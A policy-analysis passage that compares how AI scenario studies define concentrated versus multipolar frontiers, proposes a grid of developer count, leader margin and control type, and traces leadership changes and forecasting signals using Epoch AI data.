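The table compares the axes by what they combine and how they would classify two worlds. In both worlds, the developers are equally capable and sell only expensive closed models.

| Axis | What it combines | One American and one Chinese developer | Ten developers in many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Control, accessibility, infrastructure and limits on availability | Probably 1 | Unclear |
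| GO-Science, 2026 | Number of companies, number of countries, openness and price | 1 | About 3, if the four count equally |
| RAND | Number of actors and the leader's margin | Decentralised | Decentralised |
| CFG | Number of actors and whether one dominates | Decentralised | Decentralised |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Number of actors and the distance between them | Bipolar | Multiple actors |

The labels are also inconsistent in other work. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations put "two to three actors" at the concentrated end of its survey scale, where RAND's tight race between two powers would count as concentration. Saying that "most scenarios assume a concentrated frontier" therefore means little unless the scenarios share a definition.

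A single axis still has advantages. Officials can compare five scenarios on a simple chart in an afternoon, but not 210 combinations. The single axis loses little information if the components usually move together, and there are reasons to expect that they sometimes will. For example, high training costs keep newcomers out, and companies with few competitors can charge more. People at a workshop on how AI might affect hospitals may not need to know whether there are three frontier developers or six.

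But in 2026 a handful of companies built the most capable models while Chinese open-weight models were widely used, so the components did not move together. GO-Science expects much the same in 2030. A scale that averages the components would give this world a middling score, even though it has few frontier developers and high availability.

Combined axes are particularly misleading for testing policies, because a policy can change a scenario's score without changing what an official cares about. Suppose a government made the two companies in Transformation Economy cut their prices and publish the weights of their older models. The scenario's distribution score would rise, but the same two companies would still be the only ones able to train the leading systems. A world's position on RAND's axis can also stay the same despite a change that matters to officials. If mergers reduced ten evenly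 matched developers to two, the world would stay in the row for a tight race, although the two might find it much easier to agree on safety rules.

Scenario writers could keep the simple chart and add a line of facts below each scenario: the number of frontier developers, the leader's margin in months, who can block a release, and how far open-weight models trail. GO-Science's account of Transformation Economy already contains most of this. It describes two leading companies, a government that influences them without owning them, and open-weight models about 18 months behind, but it does not give the margin between the two companies.

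## Arrangements that are neither one leader nor many equals

Scenario writers can record the number of developers, the leader's margin and the type of control separately and still sort possible worlds into groups. A configuration is one combination of values for these three variables at one date. Even if each variable takes only a few values, there are about 30 configurations, and many of those labelled "multipolar" differ in ways that matter for policy.

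### A grid of 36 combinations

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Number of frontier developers | 1; 2 to 3; 4 to 7; 8 or more |
| Leader's margin over the next developer | Under 3 months; 3 to 12 months; over 12 months |
| Control of the leader | Corporate; corporate under state direction; state |

Four options for the number of developers, three for the size of the lead and three for the type of control give 36 combinations. The cut-offs are only illustrative, since nothing special happens when a lead grows from 11 months to 13 or when an eighth developer appears.

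The grid needs a rule for who counts as a frontier developer. Suppose the rule includes anyone who can train their own frontier models and is less than 24 months behind the leader. A limit of 12 months or less would make the number of developers and the size of the lead overlap as variables. The control variable covers only the leading developer, since its rivals may be controlled differently.

A lone developer belongs in the column for leads of over 12 months, because under the entry rule every other organisation is at least 24 months behind, even though the count includes no rival to measure the lead against. This removes six combinations and leaves 30.

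| Developers | Under 3 months | 3 to 12 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed | Removed | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 or more | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each 3 stands for the three types of control. Some of the remaining combinations are unlikely, such as eight developers within weeks of each other with a state project in front, but removing them would mean making a forecast.

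How many of the 30 are "multipolar" depends on the definition. Raemon and Dakara require only that no single agent has taken over the world. The political scientist Samuel Huntington defines a multipolar system as one with several major powers of comparable strength. The last row below is closest to his definition.

| Meaning of "multipolar" | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| No single agent has taken over the world | Up to 30 |
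| More than one frontier developer | 27 |
| More than one developer, and no leader over a year ahead | 18 |
| At least four developers, with the leader under three months ahead | 6 |

All 30 can meet the loosest definition because none of the three variables records a takeover.

### One leader with close followers

Huntington's 1999 Foreign Affairs essay *The Lonely Superpower* describes an in-between arrangement he called "uni-multipolar", with one superpower and several major powers. The essay argues that such a system has few defenders. The strongest states in most systems want to keep things as they are, but here the superpower would rather dominate alone and the major powers would rather be free of it.

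AI developers may have similar motives. A leader ten months ahead could gain from licensing rules that are expensive for followers to meet, while the followers could gain from rules that make the leader share its methods. Both could present their preferred rules as safety measures.

The same policy can have different effects in two worlds that most writers would call multipolar, depending on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose there are five developers, all progressing at the same pace, and a government orders only the leader to pause for six months. If the leader is one month ahead, the frontier stops advancing for about a month, until the second developer passes it. If the leader is ten months ahead, the frontier stops for the full six months.

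### Two states with companies, or one with a national project

The United States and China each have several frontier developers. The number of governments that must join an agreement to slow AI development depends on where the developers are based. Two governments could restrain eight companies based in two countries, but if each company were based in a different country, eight governments would have to agree, and each would have a reason to wait for the others. The grid puts both cases in the same cell, so a writer interested in treaties has to record location as well.

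It also matters whether other countries have taken sides. In 1984 the political scientist Frank Wayman argued that "bipolarity" conflates power concentrated in two states with alliances grouped into two camps. In twentieth-century data, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power but more likely when alliances formed two camps. The nineteenth-century data supported only the finding about power. These correlations come from a small number of great powers, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they are a good reason for a scenario with two leading countries to specify whether other countries buy from both or have had to choose one.

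Suppose that one of the two countries merges its developers into a national project and the other leaves its developers as separate companies. If both governments promised to pause, the one with the national project could order its staff to stop. The other would first need legal power over each of its companies, and a company might challenge the order in court. If both countries had national projects, this difference would disappear, but the world would be just as multipolar.

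A national project may also frighten other countries more than private companies would. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that other states would fear that it could be used against their security and sovereignty, although such a project could protect its models best. A national project has some support in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a proposal for the American government to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

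### An alliance that shares one project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in detail how an alliance might own a single project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The author expects many of the details to be wrong.

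The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent, and countries that agree to stop training frontier models 10 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States might be able to meet the vote requirement alone, because if companies bought the entire 23 percent, it would hold 52 of the 77 shares that carry votes, or 67.5 percent. The only real check would then be the need for six of the nine founders to agree.

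An American president could deploy a purely American project's best model without any other country's consent, but in Forethought's alliance the president would need the consent of five other founders. Yet if nobody else is at the frontier, both worlds are "unipolar" and fall in the grid's cell for a lone state developer.

The difference lasts only as long as the United States keeps to the treaty. Forethought would therefore place half the data centres outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the data centres down, and divide the encrypted model weights among the founding countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) cites the precedent of Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up to own a global satellite communications system. Intelsat is good evidence that states can share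 a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that they would keep sharing AGI, because no member could have overpowered the others by seizing a communications satellite.

### Rivals that depend on one supplier

Nvidia's chips account for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and up to two-thirds of those chips' total computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Google and Amazon design their own chips but still depend on an outside manufacturer. International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers 2026* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including those that cloud companies design.

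At present, a blockade of Taiwan would slow down nearly all developers outside China, as well as Chinese developers that use Nvidia's chips. If there were several independent chip manufacturers in different regions, a blockade would slow only some developers, even though the total number of developers would be the same. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a blockade would at first stop developers from adding more.

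Rivals can also depend on each other. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If the deal ended, Anthropic would lose a large supplier and SpaceX would lose a major source of revenue. SpaceX's AI models compete with Anthropic's, but SpaceX also profits when Anthropic does well enough to need more chips.

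### Different leaders in different capabilities

During George W. Bush's presidency, the political scientist Joseph Nye compared world politics to three-dimensional chess in the Belfer Center's *This is No Time for Unilateralism*. The United States was unrivalled on the military board but had to bargain with Europe as an equal on the economic one. People who called the world either unipolar or multipolar were looking at only one board.

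AI can also have different leaders in different areas. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat American models at building the visible parts of websites but was far behind them in cyber capability. A single figure for the size of the lead can't show such differences. If one developer is six months ahead in cyber capability and its rival is six months ahead in biology, an average might show no lead, even though each developer alone has the most dangerous model in the field where it is ahead.

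Which models a government should test before release depends partly on whether one company leads in every field, but not on whether the world is multipolar. Testers with little time can start with the leader's models if one company leads in everything, but if two companies lead in different fields, they need access to both companies and experts in both fields.

### Chatham House's fragmented industry

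*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, written by Bego (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House, describes another future between one leader and many equals. The United States and China still dominate frontier AI, but Bego argues that the industry may become multipolar and fragmented as more countries develop their own competitive AI.

Bego points to four trends. Defence spending gives smaller AI companies large customers. AI companies are working more closely with their governments, which makes foreign buyers distrust them. Governments also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Three American companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, and in a March 2026 poll 86 percent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington could suddenly cut off their access to critical technology. Finally, investors may lose patience with the cost of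 frontier AI, which would favour cheaper open models.

These trends could make the industry multipolar in Bego's sense without adding a single frontier developer. Bego distinguishes the race to build the best AI from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. China and, to a lesser extent, the European Union seek independence in everything from chips to software, while countries such as Brazil and Vietnam combine foreign products with a few strengths of their own. A country that adapts a Chinese open-weight model becomes less dependent on American companies, but the number of developers and the leader's margin stay the same, so the industry may stay in the same cell of the grid.

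Chatham House expects the change to leave the dominant companies with less power over their customers, but also expects some countries to sell dangerous AI tools without safeguards. Cyberattacks could also become more tempting. States hold back partly because an attack can spread to their own systems, as the NotPetya attack did in 2017 when it harmed Russian-linked organisations along with its Ukrainian targets. That risk would be smaller if countries used separate and incompatible systems.

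Bego assumes fairly steady technical progress over a short period and leaves AGI out, partly because it seemed at least several years away. The assumption of steady progress looks weaker now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. If the leaders keep accelerating, a model that is "good enough" this year may be a poor substitute next year. Bego also acknowledges that governments might support the leading companies for security reasons, which would let those companies keep spending even if investors lost interest.

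### Companies, countries and people

A world can at the same time be competitive among companies, concentrated in a few countries and controlled by very few people. Choosing which of these levels to compare is what political scientists call the level-of-analysis problem. Recent figures for frontier AI suggest a different degree of concentration at each level.

| Level | Evidence | Impression |
|---|---|---|
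| Developers | Five American laboratories with an effective number of 4.5 by compute used | Competitive |
| Chip owners | Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute | Concentrated |
| Countries | All five owners are American; Chinese companies own just over 5 percent | Very concentrated |
| People | Four people can choose the boards of three of the five laboratories' parent companies | Very concentrated |

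The ownership figures come from Epoch AI and are for the end of 2025. The five largest owners' share had risen from 63 percent in early 2024, while the Chinese share had declined over time.

The four people are Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Roytburg's *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (2026) reported that Musk was due to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes at SpaceX after its stock market listing. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts the founders' share of the votes at 60.8 percent at Meta and 52.9 percent at Google's parent company, Alphabet. By Epoch AI's estimates, the three companies' laboratories used about 52 percent of the five laboratories' compute in December 2025.

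The founders' extra votes are hard to take away. In 2026 most of the other shareholders at Meta and Alphabet supported giving every share one vote, but the founders' extra votes defeated both proposals. Holding these votes does not show who could use the strongest models unsupervised.

A policy can reduce concentration at one level and increase it at another. If ten governments each bought AI only from their own national champion, the world might gain several developers while customers in each country lost their choice of supplier. Splitting an American company in two would add a competitor but leave Europe just as dependent on the United States. A competition authority should therefore count companies, a European minister worried about losing access to AI should count countries, and someone worried about a coup should count the people who can direct the strongest AI.

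### When two categories are enough

Officials can remember two categories and discuss both in one meeting, which they cannot do with 30. Finer categories can also make an analyst look better informed than anyone is. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, there are two frontier developers if the limit is three months behind the leader, six if it is six months, and at least eight if it is 24 months. The same data could therefore put the world in any of three rows of the grid. An analyst who has an 80 percent chance of placing each of the three variables correctly, with independent errors, has a 51 percent chance of choosing the right cell.

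However, simple labels are not always easier to apply. Drezner, in *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, sees two poles, the United States and China, in data that other analysts had used to call the world multipolar. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* finds hardly any consensus on what polarity means or how to measure it. Mansfield (1993), in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*, objects that counting poles disregards both inequality among the major powers and major powers that are not poles. An analyst who says "multipolar" avoids giving a doubtful number but may still disregard both.

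The simple division between one leader and many equals works best when the question has only two answers, such as whether one agent will be able to overrule all the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) uses it this way, arguing that if a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, its developers must have aligned it correctly at the first attempt, whereas if many AIs hold one another in check, a mistake in one may be survivable. The division also suits scenarios set decades ahead, for which nobody can sensibly estimate a lead in months.

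The grid is more useful for decisions about the next few years that depend on a particular variable. An official can test whether a distinction is worth keeping by moving a scenario to the neighbouring cell and seeing whether the advice changes. Someone designing safety tests may need the same advice whether the leader is two months ahead or five, and can then merge those cells, but someone deciding whether to order the leader to pause for four months should keep them separate.

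## How the frontier has changed hands, and how scenarios model such changes

Each cell of the grid describes the frontier on one date. A scenario that covers ten years needs several cells, because the frontier has rarely stayed the same for even one year. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the number of developers within five points of the best score, counting the leader, was one in July 2023, six in July 2024 and two in January 2025.

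### How long rivals took to match GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. At the end of 2020, two developers had a model at least as good as GPT-3, but outsiders knew of only one because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021.

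OpenAI's paper came out about 18 months before DeepMind's. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had delayed its paper by four months and DeepMind by nine. Adding OpenAI's delay and subtracting DeepMind's gives a true lag of about 13 months.

Meta's OPT-175B, released 23 months after GPT-3, was the first successful attempt to copy it deliberately. Meta spent roughly $6 million on computing, including experiments, compared with OpenAI's $49 million, and needed a core team of 11 people instead of 25. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model in 2020, but they did not realise how useful it would be until OpenAI published its work.

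GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, had the top score on the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no later model has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, with 98 days. The 17 models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 held the top score for a median of about seven weeks.

### Short leads for models, long leads for OpenAI

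These figures show how long each model led, so a developer that beats its own record starts a new lead. Counting by developer gives much longer leads. The table uses the release dates and scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

| Developer with the top score | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
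| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 or later | At least 180 |

OpenAI had the top score for about 86 percent of this period. Its leads lasted about 200 days on average, and its rivals' leads lasted 42. These figures fit both the claim that nobody stays ahead for long and the claim that OpenAI is nearly always ahead.

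Many of these changes are smaller than the error in the scores. On 5 February 2026, for instance, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that are 0.3 points apart. The date in the last row is uncertain for the same reason. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead in the scores used for the table, but Fable 5 leads by 0.8 in Epoch AI's September scores. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks and models, so the order can change without a new release.

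### Developers that arrived, left and returned

Google came within two points of the top score in May 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, came within four points in February 2025 with Grok 3, but has never had the top score. SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, acquired xAI in February 2026. This left the number of frontier developers unchanged, because SpaceX did not train frontier models itself.

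DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights. R1 was three points behind o1 and ahead of every scored model from Google, Anthropic and Meta, although Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek stayed in second place for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, was more than 11 points behind the leader.

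Meta fell behind the frontier and then came back. In July 2024 its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind the best model in the world, but in April 2025 Llama 4 was 12 points behind. A year later Muse Spark brought Meta back within four points, but this time Meta sold access to the model and did not release the weights.

### The frontier on four dates

The next table counts developers by how far their best released model was behind the top score. All the leaders were companies.

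| Date | Within 5 points | Within 8 points | Leader's margin over the next developer | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | 1 | 2 | OpenAI, 6.5 points (13 months) | Little |
| 31 July 2024 | 6 | 6 | Anthropic, 1.0 point (2 months) | Little |
| 31 January 2025 | 2 | 3 | OpenAI, 3.0 points (under 3 months) | Little |
| 15 June 2026 | 2 | 5 | OpenAI, 3.0 points (under 3 months) | The government had just blocked Anthropic's best models |

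The gaps in months are rough conversions from points, assuming progress of 6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards. For example, Anthropic was 13 months behind in July 2023 by this measure, but it overtook GPT-4 seven months later.

Between July 2024 and January 2025, the number of developers within five points of the top score fell from six to two, although none had closed or merged. OpenAI's reasoning models had raised the top score by almost 13 points, and only DeepSeek had kept up. A new technique can therefore reduce the number of developers at the frontier even if every developer keeps improving.

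The American government's order of 12 June 2026 widened OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, although neither company had become better or worse at building AI. With Fable 5 switched off, Anthropic's best available model was 3.0 points behind OpenAI's instead of 0.3.

### Why future leads may last longer

The top score passed from one developer to another eight times in the 39 months before Fable 5's release, or about once every five months. If the leader had a one in five chance of losing its place each month, its chance of keeping it for a year would be 7 percent (0.8^12). If the monthly risk were one in 20, that chance would be 54 percent (0.95^12).

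AI that does most of the research could make the lower rate more realistic, because the leader's advantage would then speed up its own work. Followers might also learn less than before if the leader used its best model only internally, because this would create no publicity about the model's abilities. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models, followed by sponsored computing power and free software for large training runs.

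A lead of the same number of weeks would also matter more. If progress were ten times faster, a developer seven weeks behind would trail by 19 points and would no longer count as a frontier developer under either limit in the table.

### Branch points, transition rules and events

Scenario writers can include such changes in three ways. A branch point splits the story into different endings. A transition rule moves the world from one configuration to another either when a condition is met, as in "if one company is a year ahead, the government takes control of its releases", or with a set probability each month. An event, such as a theft or a merger, changes one or more variables on a date the writer chooses.

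Rules make a writer's assumptions easier to check. For example, a single monthly rate for losing the lead would fit the history badly, because OpenAI kept the lead about five times as long as its rivals did. A writer might give each developer its own rate, but nine leads are too few to estimate those rates well.

Some scenario methods leave out causes of change. CFG set aside ten "upstream" factors, including weak security at AI companies, a global recession and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because they matter mainly through the nine factors it kept. This limits the number of combinations, but a writer who wants to explain how the world moves from one combination to another has to put those factors back as events. GO-Science leaves policy interventions out of its 2026 scenarios so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. Officials who want to study a treaty or a nationalisation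 have to add it themselves.

### The endings of "Plateau" and "Big AI"

In "Plateau", by the Centre for Future Generations, AI progress slows and investors lose interest. At the start of 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, begins a last training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. The scenario branches on whether the run works.

In the first ending, "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close or become consultancies, so only the largest companies can continue. Cheap open models remain available and AI becomes an ordinary tool. The loss of funding reduces the number of companies, but people still have wide access to AI.

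In the second ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and a new technique gives FrontierAI a lead. Rivals hire its researchers and learn its methods, and four months later OmniAI releases the weights of a model that is about as good, which ends the lead. A group of researchers then removes the model's safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use the modified model for large-scale hacking. The United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ban gives closed developers an advantage, and small businesses end up paying them for protection.

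The two endings of "Plateau" split clearly, because they begin with different answers to one technical question. The split in "Big AI" is less clear. In the version on the Centre for Future Generations website, the United States restricts open-weight models above 10^26 operations in both endings. In "The agent economy", Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and the European company NimbusAI builds one that can compete with the best American systems. One of the five leading American companies leaves the European market.

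In "Silicon blackmail", the American restriction also applies abroad, and Europe responds with surprise audits and larger fines. Two American companies suspend their European services, and the other three threaten to follow. The European Commission refuses to give in, and American companies begin pausing operations across the EU. The endings differ in how far the American rule reaches, how Europe responds and how well a European developer does, so a reader cannot tell which of these matters most.

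In the PDF by Özcan and colleagues, "Silicon blackmail" instead follows a series of mergers and ends with the European Union backing down. Anyone citing that ending as an example of corporate power should therefore say which version they mean.

### Signs that a change has happened

A forecaster can settle a question only if it has a threshold, a deadline and a source. CFG's factors have thresholds, but one is outdated. CFG counts an open-weight model as "powerful" only if training it took more than 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a hundredth of that for V4 Pro. Dangerous open-weight models could therefore appear without passing CFG's threshold, and the bans in "Plateau" and "Big AI" would not cover V4 Pro.

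A test based on capability would be harder to miss. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been eight points behind closed ones on average since January 2026. A forecaster could ask whether an open-weight model will come within two points of the best closed model by 31 December 2027.

Each sign below has a deadline of 31 December 2028. A "frontier developer" here is one whose best released model scores within eight points of the top model on Epoch AI's index.

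| Event | Likely effect | Sign that would settle the question | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Fewer developers | Two frontier developers complete a merger | SpaceX and xAI, but only xAI was a frontier developer |
| Theft | Smaller margin | The developer or a government confirms that outsiders copied a frontier model's full weights | No confirmed case |
| Loss of funding | Fewer developers | OpenAI's or Anthropic's quarterly compute spending falls to half its level a year earlier | None; both were increasing their spending in 2026 |
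| Nationalisation | More state direction | A government gains most of the votes in a frontier developer, or decides what it trains for at least 90 days | The order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days and did not cover training |
| Treaty | More state direction | A binding limit on AI development takes effect in at least 20 countries, including the United States, China and the EU's members | None |
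| New technique | Larger margin | A new model beats every other developer's best by at least eight points | o1 in December 2024, by 8.4 points |

The treaty threshold is adapted from CFG's. Questions about loss of funding can use Epoch AI's data on compute spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Questions about scores should also set the date for reading the index, for instance 30 days after a model's release. Otherwise, a recalculation years later could push a result that had met the threshold, such as o1's 8.4 points, below it.

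Forecasters can also test the two scenarios directly. If the top score rises by less than 6 points during 2027, progress will have been slower than it was before reasoning models, as "Plateau" would suggest. "The agent economy" requires a European developer near the frontier, so they could ask whether one will be within 8 points of the top by 31 December 2027. France's Mistral was that close in July 2024, but it was almost 12 points behind when it released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025.

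Thefts and informal government pressure are the hardest changes to detect. A company may not know that someone has copied its model, or may keep quiet about it, so the absence of a confirmed theft by 2028 would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive resisted a request to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If he had quietly agreed, the government would have controlled the release without issuing an order that forecasters could find.
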